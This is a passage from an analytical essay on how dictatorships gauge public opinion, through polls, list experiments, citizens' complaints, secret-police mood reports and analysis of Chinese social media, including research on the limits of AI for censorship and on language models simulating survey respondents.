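Only 34% of the Party's own members told CBOS that they would vote for the government side. The leaders hoped to win over undecided voters. Janusz Reykowski, a social psychologist on the Politburo who planned the campaign, assumed that Solidarity's campaigning would bore people, so he saved the main effort for the last week.

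On the CBOS figures, the government needed 35 of the 45 undecided percentage points to draw level, or nearly four in five. On OBOP's last figures, it would have lost even if every undecided voter had chosen it. OBOP's polls had also shown the undecided moving to the opposition, as their share fell by nine points in three weeks while the opposition's rose by ten. On 4 June Solidarity's candidates won 160 of the 161 seats and 92 places in the Senate, according to Przystanek Historia's *Wybory kontraktowe 89*.

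Not everyone in the leadership had misread the polls. Przystanek Historia's *June elections the swan song of the Polish communism* contrasts Zygmunt Czarzasty, who ran the campaign and feared that the Party might win by too much, with Andrzej Werblan, who had predicted in March that it would suffer a dramatic defeat. Researchers at CBOS disagreed about what their data meant. Prime Minister Rakowski wrote in his diary on 16 May that if ten million people listened to the opposition, "we are all lost", according to Radio Kraków's *30 lat temu odbyły się częściowo wolne wybory parlamentarne zakończone zwycięstwem Solidarności*.

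Ligarski goes further and suspects that the shock on both sides was largely feigned, since a poll in the middle of May had already given Solidarity 90% of the Senate. But some of the surprise was surely real. Members of Solidarity's committee in Wrocław later admitted that when their own pollster predicted two thirds of the vote, they thought he was too optimistic. Sułek and Ligarski also mostly describe different months. The government relied on the misleading polls when it agreed to the election, and it received the accurate ones when it was too late to back out.

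A secret poll, like a private report from the barracks, can't persuade the opposition that the ruler is popular. But publishing a poll is risky if it shows that the ruler is unpopular. *Public opinion in Poland's transition to market economy* argues that polling in the 1980s revealed deep antipathy to the leadership and so eroded its remaining legitimacy.

### Why did East Germany close its institute?

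East Germany's ruling party founded its own polling institute on 22 April 1964. The institute reported to the Politburo on public moods and views, and the party kept both the institute and its findings secret. On 17 January 1979 the party's Secretariat approved its closure, and Erich Honecker, the party leader, ordered its files shredded, according to Archivportal-D's *Institut für Meinungsforschung beim ZK der SED von 1965 bis 1975*. The historian Heinz Niemann later published surviving reports in *Meinungsforschung in der DDR*.

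The archive's note records the decision but not the motive. Most likely, Honecker disliked the results. The last surviving survey, from 1976, showed the government's approval falling. Costabile-Heming reports in *Heinz Niemann*, a review of that book, that Honecker ignored the decline and twisted the figures into good news. But the institute had also lost its protectors. Werner Lamberz, the Politburo member responsible for it, died in a helicopter crash in March 1978, and its director left the same year. Losing them might explain the closure, but not the shredding of its files. If Honecker had merely thought the institute unnecessary, he could have sent the files to an archive, although a wish to keep its work secret would also explain the shredding.

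A polling institute exists only as long as the ruler wants it, but conscripts get letters from home whether or not he is interested in public opinion. A successor who wants to know what the public thinks can therefore learn from conscripts immediately, while a polling institute takes years to rebuild. Honecker had also destroyed the polling records that would have shown a successor how opinion had changed.

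### Asking a question that nobody has to answer

If 85% of people tell an interviewer that they support their president, the poll doesn't show how many of them are hiding their real views. The list experiment, which researchers also used in Algeria, gets around this by asking people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

Suppose 2,000 people take part. Half of them see three harmless statements, such as "I drink tea every day", and agree with 1.4 of them on average. The other half see the same three plus "I support the president", and agree with 2.0 on average. The extra statement adds 0.6, so about 60% of people support the president. Since 85% say openly that they do, 25 people in every 100 seem to be pretending.

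The method has a price. Counts vary a good deal from person to person, typically by about 0.9, and the researcher is comparing two groups of 1,000. The margin of error is therefore

1.96 × √(0.9² / 1,000 + 0.9² / 1,000) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 percentage points either way. A direct question put to all 2,000 people would have a margin of less than 2 points. To match it, the list experiment would need about 50,000 people.

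The list can also fail to protect the people who most need protection. If a respondent opposes the president, drinks no tea and agrees with nothing else on the list, his truthful answer is "none", which reveals his opposition. He may say "one" instead, and the estimate of support will then be too high.

A subtler error is that people count less carefully when a list is longer and may leave out items they agree with, which lowers the estimate. Researchers call this artificial deflation, and they can check for it with a placebo, an extra statement that nobody has any reason to lie about. Suppose that 70% of people openly say they own a bicycle, but the list experiment gives 60%. Fear doesn't explain that ten-point gap, so if the same method puts support for the president at 60%, the true figure may be closer to 70%.

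### Russia and China

In early 2015 the political scientists Timothy Frye and Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues ran list experiments to measure support for Vladimir Putin. They estimated it at roughly 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked directly, and concluded that his popularity was largely real.

They repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022. This time the list estimates of Putin's support were 10 to 20 points below his direct rating. Placebo lists also produced estimates that were too low, so some or all of the gap may have come from the method rather than from more Russians hiding their opposition. The researchers published the result as a warning about list experiments and declined to say how popular Putin was.

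Their warning matters for China, where the gap between direct surveys and list experiments is much larger. Direct surveys routinely find that more than 90% of citizens support the government. When Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick used list experiments, they found that between 50% and 70% supported the Communist Party. They also estimated that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the party. They treat their support figures as an upper limit, because some people may be too frightened to answer honestly even in a list experiment. But if Chinese respondents undercount long lists, as Russians seem to, the figures could be too low, so true support could be higher or lower than they suggest. Even if they were too low by as much as in Russia, a substantial gap would remain.

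Even a rough estimate of this kind is useful to a ruler, because it shows that the 90% is inflated. He couldn't learn that from any number of direct questions. The estimate doesn't show why people object to him.

### What wartime polls can and cannot show

Polls since Russia's invasion of Ukraine show that what people are asked matters as much as whether they answer honestly. U.S. Army T2COM G-2's *Russian and Ukrainian Home Fronts Straining Under War Fatigue* (2026) collects surveys, mainly by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. In October 2025, 85% of Russians approved of Putin and 74% supported the war. Yet 55% opposed a relative signing a contract to fight in it, and support for relatives signing up had fallen 22 points since May 2023.

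If the figures describe the same population, at least 29% of Russians say they support the war but oppose a relative's taking part. Some of them may be hiding their opposition to the war, while others may sincerely want it to go on without their sons. The Kremlin would learn more about public tolerance from the question about relatives, because it concerns a sacrifice people might have to make. That question is also easier to answer honestly, because a mother can say she doesn't want her son at the front without saying anything disloyal about the president.

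Pollsters can also ask about a policy before the government adopts it, which an officer listening to his men cannot do. In one experiment, 73% of Russians said they would back Putin if he ended the war without concessions, but only 30% if he ended it and gave territory back. However, people are poor at predicting how they will feel, and a father may change his mind about what he told an interviewer once his son is called up.

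People who refuse to be interviewed are a harder problem for pollsters than people who lie. Suppose that three in ten of the people approached agree to an interview, and that 74% of those interviewed support the war. If none of the refusers support it, true support is 22%, and if all of them do, it is 92%. If refusers are half as likely to support it as respondents, it is 48%. The pollster cannot tell from the interviews alone which figure is right, however many he carries out. He can compare the respondents' age, sex and education with the census, but that will not tell him whether people of the same age, sex and education refused because they opposed the war.

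Little is known about the Kremlin's own polls. In November 2022 the independent news site Meduza reported on a confidential survey for the Federal Protective Service, the agency that guards Russia's leaders. It found that 55% of Russians favoured peace talks with Ukraine and 25% wanted to go on fighting. Meduza relied on a leak, but Levada's published polls from 2023 to 2025 also found that more Russians wanted to end the war than to continue it, which makes the result believable. So the Kremlin probably knew that many people were tired of the war, but it kept fighting.

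According to U.S. Army T2COM G-2, the Kremlin and the Russian media also use published poll figures to claim that the public supports the invasion of Ukraine. A ruler who does this gives people another reason to falsify their answers, because they can see that the answers will be used as proof of loyalty.

### Complaints bring news that nobody asked for

Citizens' complaints resemble soldiers' grumbling more than poll answers do, because people choose what to complain about and have a reason to do so. Russians can submit appeals to the president online, by letter or in person, but they have to identify themselves. The appeals are usually about matters such as utilities, roads or benefits.

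The political scientist Hannah Chapman has analysed about 1.7 million of these appeals, sent between 2017 and 2023, using the Presidential Administration's monthly summaries. According to Stanford University's *The Information Paradox* (2026), she compared four crises. She expected it to matter how quickly a crisis touched people's daily lives and whether the state became more repressive.

| Crisis | Effect on daily life | Repression | Appeals about the crisis | Everyday appeals |
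|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension reform, 2018 | Gradual | Low | Rose modestly | Normal |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Immediate | Low | Rose significantly | Stable |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Distant for many at first | High | Stayed relatively low | Relatively low |
| Mobilisation, September 2022 | Immediate | High | Rose dramatically | Still low |

After the mobilisation, about 42.3% of appeals concerned military matters. People who had kept quiet about the invasion wrote to the president under their own names when the army might take someone in their family. Chapman concludes that people will overcome their fear to complain about an urgent problem, but only about that problem.

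A hypothetical month shows how this could mislead an official. The 1.7 million appeals come to about 20,000 a month. Suppose that after a call-up, everyday appeals fall to 15,000 and 11,000 people write about the army. The military share is then 42.3%, and the total has risen by 30%. An official who watches only the total will think that citizens have become more willing to speak, but complaints about heating and hospitals have fallen by a quarter even though neither service has improved.

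The appeals about mobilisation also show less about opinion than their number suggests. A woman who asks the president to exempt her husband may support the war, oppose it or have no view. Some wives and mothers of mobilised men made a more general demand, for a time limit on service. Their movement, Put' Domoy ("Way Home"), had more than 35,000 members on its Telegram channel by late 2023. It avoided criticising Putin or the war, and many of the women came from his conservative base. The government could have learned from them how much longer loyal families would put up with open-ended service. Instead, the government refused permits for large rallies and, in May 2024, declared the movement a foreign agent.

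Complaints can also fall because people have stopped expecting help. Martin Dimitrov, who studied complaints in the archives of communist Bulgaria, argues that people wrote to the authorities as long as they expected help, and that the leaders valued complaints partly as a measure of this trust. In the late 1980s Bulgarians wrote less, although their lives were not improving, because they no longer believed the state would keep its promises. A leader who took each complaint as a sign of discontent would have thought the country was growing calmer in the years before the government fell. He would have needed another source to find out whether the problems people used to write about had gone away.

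Complaints are easier to act on than the mood of the ranks, because a letter about a broken boiler includes an address. If the ruler repairs the boiler, the neighbours have a reason to write too. If he ignores complaints, people stop sending them, so this source suits a government that is able and willing to fix things.

### Could a language model answer for the public?

Researchers have begun to use language models to simulate respondents. They describe a person to the model, for example a 45-year-old nurse in a provincial town, and ask it to answer a survey as she would. This might appeal to a ruler because it costs almost nothing, and because real people may be afraid to answer honestly or may refuse to take part.

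Tests of simulated respondents have been discouraging so far, even where people speak freely. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built simulated "twins" of members of an American survey panel, using detailed information each person had already given. They compared the twins with the real people in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.2 on average, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. The twins were better at predicting how people ranked relative to one another than at predicting the average answer, which is what a government would want to know. They also worked better for educated, better-off and politically moderate people. A ruler who relied on them would therefore get the least accurate picture of the poor and the angry.

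Censorship adds a further difficulty, because models learn from published text. Hannah Waight and colleagues found in 2025 that the data companies use to train language models included Chinese state media. They also found that commercial models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. A simulated Chinese farmer might therefore repeat the claims of state newspapers to the leaders who control those newspapers.

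An engineer could try to correct this by training the model on a country's real survey answers until its own answers match them. But if people hide their opinions out of fear, some of those survey answers are false. If 90% of respondents say they support the Party and only 60% do, a model that reproduces the 90% will pass the test and still be wrong by 30 points. To find the error, the engineer would need to know what people say when they are not afraid, and a ruler who had that information would not need the model.

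## Could surveillance and the analysis of online speech replace it?

People who would never criticise the government to a pollster may still do so to a neighbour. A ruler can try to overhear these conversations, which is partly why Nazi Germany and East Germany used informers.

The SD (Sicherheitsdienst) was the intelligence service of the SS, the Nazi Party's paramilitary elite. From 1938 it sent Nazi leaders regular secret summaries of what people were saying, now known as the *Meldungen aus dem Reich* ("Reports from the Reich"). Informants noted remarks they heard at work or in shops, and staff in Berlin condensed them. The SD was not responsible for the things people complained about, such as rations and air raids, so it could pass on their complaints without blaming itself, unlike an officer reporting on his own company.

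German History in Documents and Images reprints part of a report that the SD sent to the Party Chancellery on 29 November 1943. The report said that trust in the leadership had declined and that the remaining trust depended on everyone sharing the burdens of the war fairly. People lost trust above all when some could escape those burdens through "back doors". This information about what the public would tolerate was useful because the leaders could have closed the back doors without giving up the war.

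The leaders disliked the reports. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, thought them defeatist, and from mid-1943 the SD sent them to fewer people. In the summer of 1944 Martin Bormann, head of the Party Chancellery, and Robert Ley, head of the Nazi labour organisation, forbade their officials to work for the SD, less than a year after Bormann's office had received the warning about back doors.

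East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, wrote mood reports on the "reactions of the public" from 1958 to 1989. A file from Leipzig contains some of the material behind them, including accounts from informers with cover names such as "Wolfram" and "Edith Wittig", according to the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Berichterstattung des Stellvertreters Aufklärung und der Abt. XVIII über die Stimmung*. The file also covers a meeting of the Party's Central Committee and the city's bid for the Olympic Games.

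In *Bevölkerungsstimmungen in der geschlossenen Gesellschaft*, the historian Jens Gieseke studies the Stasi's reports on the public mood as a substitute for public debate in the 1960s and 1970s, and examines their limits. East German newspapers did not print readers' real complaints, so the leaders had to learn of them from the secret police. But the Stasi's job was to find enemies, and its officers tended to see hostile influence behind ordinary discontent. Anyone reading the reports had to separate the complaint from the officer's explanation of it, as readers of the Chinese army's bulletins did.

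Historians can check the Stasi's reports against secret West German surveys. *Auf der Suche nach der schweigenden Mehrheit Ost* (Gieseke 2015) describes these surveys, which the Munich institute Infratest carried out between 1968 and 1989. Infratest could not send interviewers to East Germany, so it asked West Germans to answer on behalf of East Germans they knew. The West Germans had no reason to fear the Stasi, but East Germans with friends in the West were not typical. A project at the research centre ZZF Potsdam compares the surveys with the Stasi's reports to reconstruct how opinion changed.

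In 1989 the Stasi reported accurately but late. Stasi-Mediathek, the online archive of its files, has a report that the Stasi wrote for the Party leadership after protests had broken out across the country. By then even supporters of the regime were criticising the leaders, and the most loyal officials could see why so many people were leaving. The leaders hardly needed informers to know that the country was in trouble. Honecker later said he had never paid much attention to such reports because he could find the same things in the Western media.

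Informers also make people wary of one another, which leaves the informers with less to report. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu 2020) describes a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Informers and digital monitoring both deterred people from taking part in civic life, because people feared punishment. Digital monitoring was less likely to damage trust between people, since nobody had to intrude into their private lives. People who still trust their friends will go on complaining to them, and they now do much of it in writing on networks that the government can read.

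### How well did Weibo posts predict strikes?

The best figures on what a government could learn this way come from Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, used 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013, about 95% of all posts published there in those years. They searched for words connected with strikes, protests and other unrest, then compared the dates of the matching posts with the dates of 545 large events reported by Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster.

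The table gives the average number of posts in one day from the prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) where an event took place.

| Event | Ordinary day | Day before | Day of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent clashes with the authorities | 0.7 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Protests | 4.4 | 54.3 | 62.6 |
| Strikes | 2.5 | 48.1 | 167.3 |
| Anti-Japanese demonstrations | 4.5 | 924.6 | 2,036.6 |
| Coal mine accidents | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

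The study included coal mine accidents as a check, because nobody can discuss an accident before it happens. Posts about these accidents did not rise the day before, so wrong dates are unlikely to explain the rise in posts before strikes and protests.

Qin and colleagues then tried a simple alarm that flagged a prefecture whenever anyone there wrote a post containing one of the keywords. It caught 115 of 130 strikes and 42 of 43 anti-Japanese demonstrations one day in advance. But it also flagged 104,241 of the 346,020 days in the strike data, or 30%. Picking 30% of days at random would have caught about 39 strikes, so the alarm was much better than chance, but only about one in 900 warnings was followed by a strike.

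People can sort through the warnings quickly. The researchers read all the strike posts from the 100 busiest days in about two hours and found 23 strikes they already knew about and 14 they had missed. Some of those posts were probably about strikes already under way, so the exercise shows how well a government could detect strikes rather than how early.

The results make surveillance look better in one respect, because Qin and colleagues were measuring how useful online speech is when people are fairly willing to speak. The authorities had ordered services in March 2012 to make users reveal their identities, but three years later the companies had not fully complied. The researchers also found no sign that the government systematically closed the accounts of people who wrote about unrest. They tested their alarm on strikes and anti-Japanese demonstrations because censors were less likely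 to delete posts about them. The alarm might do worse for clashes with the police, about which people wrote far less.

Weibo was also informative about local officials. Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials who were later charged with corruption with 480 similar officials who were not. Between two and seven months before the charge, an average of 3.9 posts linked a charged official's name with corruption, compared with 0.4 for the others. Some of those posts may have prompted the investigation. But 133 of the charged officials, a majority, had never appeared in such a post by two months before the authorities first acted against them.

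Users wrote much more kindly about national leaders than about local ones. Posts that mentioned Xi Jinping contained more positive words than negative ones, while posts that mentioned village Party secretaries contained far more negative words than positive ones. Like Mao's soldiers, these users may have trusted their leader or only been careful about what they said.

Allowing people to speak also creates risks for the ruler. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) found in *Social Media and Collective Action in China* that despite strict censorship, social media considerably increased the spread of protests and strikes from one city to another between 2009 and 2017. A conscript army creates a similar problem, since it may inform the ruler about the public while also encouraging people to protest.

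### How reports can become more confident and less accurate

If the ruler responds by frightening people into silence, he learns less from what they post. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in the Foreign Affairs essay *Spirals of Delusion* that artificial intelligence could make this worse. They were answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had suggested in 2018 that machine learning might turn the concentration of information in one place from dictatorships' main handicap into their decisive advantage. They wrote that data affecting officials' careers are seldom reported honestly, and that a program trained on such data will reproduce the errors in them. Democracies get biased results too, but open criticism gives them a better chance of noticing.

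An invented example shows how the errors build up. Suppose a program estimates the public mood from the posts of 1,000 people on a social network. Everyone who is content posts approval. Angry people either criticise the government openly, criticise it in code, pretend to approve, or write nothing. Censors delete half of the open criticism. Engineers train the program on the remaining posts, and it misclassifies coded criticism as approval.

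After the first report, the ruler tightens censorship and punishes some critics. Fewer people then risk writing openly, although more people are angry.

| Report | Angry | Openly critical | Critical in code | Pretending to approve | Silent | Anger that the program finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 200 | 0 | 80 | 120 | 13% |
| Second | 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 7% |
| Third | 600 | 30 | 180 | 180 | 210 | 2% |

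Anger has risen from 40% to 60%, but the anger visible to the ruler has fallen from 13% to 2%. He will probably conclude that tightening worked and tighten again.

The usual measures of reliability would reassure him. If the real network had ten million posts in each period, the margin of sampling error would shrink from about 0.02 of a percentage point to 0.01. The engineers could also test the program on posts that people have already labelled. If those labels treat coded posts as approval, a program that called every post approving would match 98% of the labels in the third period.

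The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He uses the term "authoritarian data problem" to mean that citizens under repression adjust what they write, which leaves less useful information for training AI. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang took 10 million Weibo posts and scored their sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used. He found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, and that the loss was greatest in political crises. Adding more posts of the same kind hardly helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the writers had not faced Chinese censorship, improved accuracy significantly.

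Yang's experiment was about recognising sensitive posts, and outside data help much more with that than with estimating how many people are angry. If posts from abroad taught the program in the example to understand every coded message, it would find 25% of the visible posts critical in the third period instead of 2%, still far below the 60% of people who are angry. No program could recognise the rest of the angry people's criticism in their posts, because they wrote nothing or wrote the opposite of what they thought.

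The censors could include the deleted posts in the estimate, since they have seen them. In the example, this would raise the estimate only from 25% to 27%. The ruler loses little information through deletion as long as someone counts the deleted posts. Soviet censors likewise learned from letters that never reached the soldiers. The ruler loses far more information when deletion frightens people into not writing.

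*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026), by the activist and former Hong Kong legislator Nathan Law, gives an example of how people learn to hold back. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about it, but the message vanished from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. Someone who has seen this happen may tell the next joke in person, where software that analyses online speech will miss it.

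Language models might summarise millions of posts for officials better than a keyword search. Officials have published little about whether they use the models this way, and research from 2025 and 2026 has focused on censorship and on bias in the models' answers. Law reports that AI systems on Chinese platforms do the first scan, while human reviewers still judge ambiguous cases.

Officials have reason for caution, because the bias that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese-language answers extends beyond China. Fortune (2026) reports an audit with 6,051 prompts about 37 countries, in which several American models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the country's main language than in English. The audit tested how models described countries, not how they summarised citizens' posts. A model may still show the same bias when it interprets an ambiguous post,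 because it learned the language partly from state media.

Farrell later called the 2022 essay's claims plausible but unproven, and thought Yang had done the harder work of testing them. One reader of his article objected that the Chinese Communist Party did not need especially reliable data, because it had ruled since 1949 with reports from local officials and informants, and those methods would probably keep working. This is a fair point about the Party's survival, but the Party also survived the famine of 1959 to 1961, so a government can stay in power while knowing far too little about its people.

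Another reader doubted Yang's assumption that a crisis brings out people's true preferences. If people exaggerate their anger when a crowd is angry, some of the apparent loss of accuracy during a crisis may occur because people change what they say rather than because they reveal what they had always thought. Either way, a program trained in quiet years would be least reliable during a crisis, when the ruler most needed it.

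### What people do as well as what they write

Even when the data is censored, surveillance has advantages over soldiers' mood as a source of information. A government can count posts within minutes, while a complaint from a farmer's son may take weeks to reach it through the barracks. It can cover almost everyone who carries a phone, including women and older people, whom most conscript armies leave out. It can also identify who is complaining and record movement, purchases and absence from work, which are harder to fake than opinions.

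Such records could give a ruler early warning of the kind of resistance that hurts him most. If farmers respond to a grain levy by sowing less, satellite photographs will show the bare fields in spring, months before the poor harvest. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone saying something disloyal, so fear of speaking doesn't distort it.

But behaviour seldom reveals its cause. If a tenth of a factory's workers stay away on Monday, they may have flu, be looking for better pay, or be protesting against a rise in food prices. The manager's records look the same in all three cases. A soldier who grumbles to his bunkmates, however, usually tells them the reason.

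Surveillance is worse at identifying individual opponents than its reputation suggests. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It would find most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police pursue everyone it flags, they create new grievances, but if they raise the threshold to flag fewer people, they miss real opponents.

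This objection is much weaker when the ruler wants to know the mood of the public, because common opinions are easier to measure than rare intentions. Suppose the same system looks for discontent, and 30% of people are discontented. It would correctly flag 29.7% of the population and wrongly flag 0.7%, for a total of 30.4%, which is close to the true figure. It is hard to keep the accuracy at 99%, though, when people know about the system and change what they write.

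Officials can also falsify the data. During the pandemic, China gave each citizen a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel or even leave home. In 2022, when rural banks in Henan province failed to pay out savings, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. A leader in Beijing who trusted the codes would have seen signs of infection instead of a banking scandal.

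In China, local police and neighbourhood workers still have to act on what cameras and software detect, and they may avoid risky or tedious work. According to Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center (2026), the sociologist Han Zhang argues that the government has solved this problem by monitoring its agents as well as the public. Monitoring may make them patrol more diligently, but it won't necessarily make them franker about how people feel, because officials who know their superiors are tracking them have more reason to worry about what they report.

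### Does a better-informed ruler give way?

In May 2013 some residents of Chengdu called on Weibo for a demonstration against a chemical plant. The city government saw the posts and made that Saturday and Sunday working days, with compulsory school for students. Only a few hundred people demonstrated, according to Qin and colleagues, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000. The officials had learned what people objected to and when they planned to protest, and used this to keep them at work and school.

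Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance should normally lead a ruler to arrest opponents instead of spending on public services. Without surveillance, the ruler knows that some citizens are radical opponents but not which ones. Radicals are hard to win over, but they need moderates to join them, so he can keep moderates at home by spending money on services that everyone uses. Once surveillance shows him who the radicals are, he can arrest them and save the money.

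If the ruler chooses whichever option costs less, better surveillance can lead him to replace public services with repression. Suppose, using invented figures, that a county has 500 radicals and that spending 20 million yuan on public services would keep the moderates content. Watching or detaining one suspect costs 10,000 yuan. If the police can narrow the search only to 10,000 suspects, repression costs 100 million yuan, so the ruler pays for services. If a new system narrows it to 1,000 suspects, repression costs 10 million yuan, and he can cut the services.

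Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, which began in 2001 and gave Chinese police population databases and tools for tracking identity cards and monitoring the internet. It later added street cameras. Counties finished their systems at different times, so Xu compared changes in spending and arrests in counties that had a system with changes over the same years in counties that did not. After the systems arrived, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and spent less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods.

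Counties may have installed the systems early because officials expected trouble, which would raise arrests even without the systems. Xu got the same result using several methods of accounting for this. He limits his claim to stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil or similar income, and his evidence comes from one country. Still, his findings cast doubt on the hope that a dictator who knows more about his people will treat them better.

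Part of the reason is the kind of information the system provides. News from soldiers' families is mostly about a policy, such as a levy that leaves too little seed, and a ruler can reduce the discontent by changing the policy. A ruler given a list of activists is more likely to arrest them. This is a difference of degree, because the Soviet army in 1930 also turned its soldiers' complaints into lists of men to expel, and a government could use online posts to find failing policies.

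Arrests may not keep people quiet, however. In the formal model in Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, citizens who expect a well-informed government to repress more are afraid. But if they have access to public information, surveillance can also give them an opportunity to coordinate and so increase dissent.

### What the health codes could not show

By the autumn of 2022 China had kept its strict pandemic controls for almost three years, and the health codes gave the authorities an unusually detailed record of who could go where. In October someone hung banners attacking the "dictator" from the Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. On 7 December the government announced its largest easing of the controls, although economic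 strain was also pushing it to do so. The police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

Surveillance data could have shown which neighbourhoods had been under lockdown longest, which shops had lost their customers and, afterwards, whose phones had been near the demonstrations. It could not have shown how many people who stayed at home would have joined in if they had been less afraid. Soldiers' letters from home would not have shown this either, because most people do not know what they themselves would have done.

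In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why protest is so hard to predict. Suppose that in a crowd of 100 people, one will protest alone, one will join if somebody else has started, one will join if two have, and so on up to a person who needs to see 99. The first person starts, the next follows, and soon all 100 are protesting. If the person who needed to see one other is replaced by somebody who needs to see two, the first person still starts, but nobody joins. The day before, both crowds would have sent the same messages, bought the same food and carried the same green codes.
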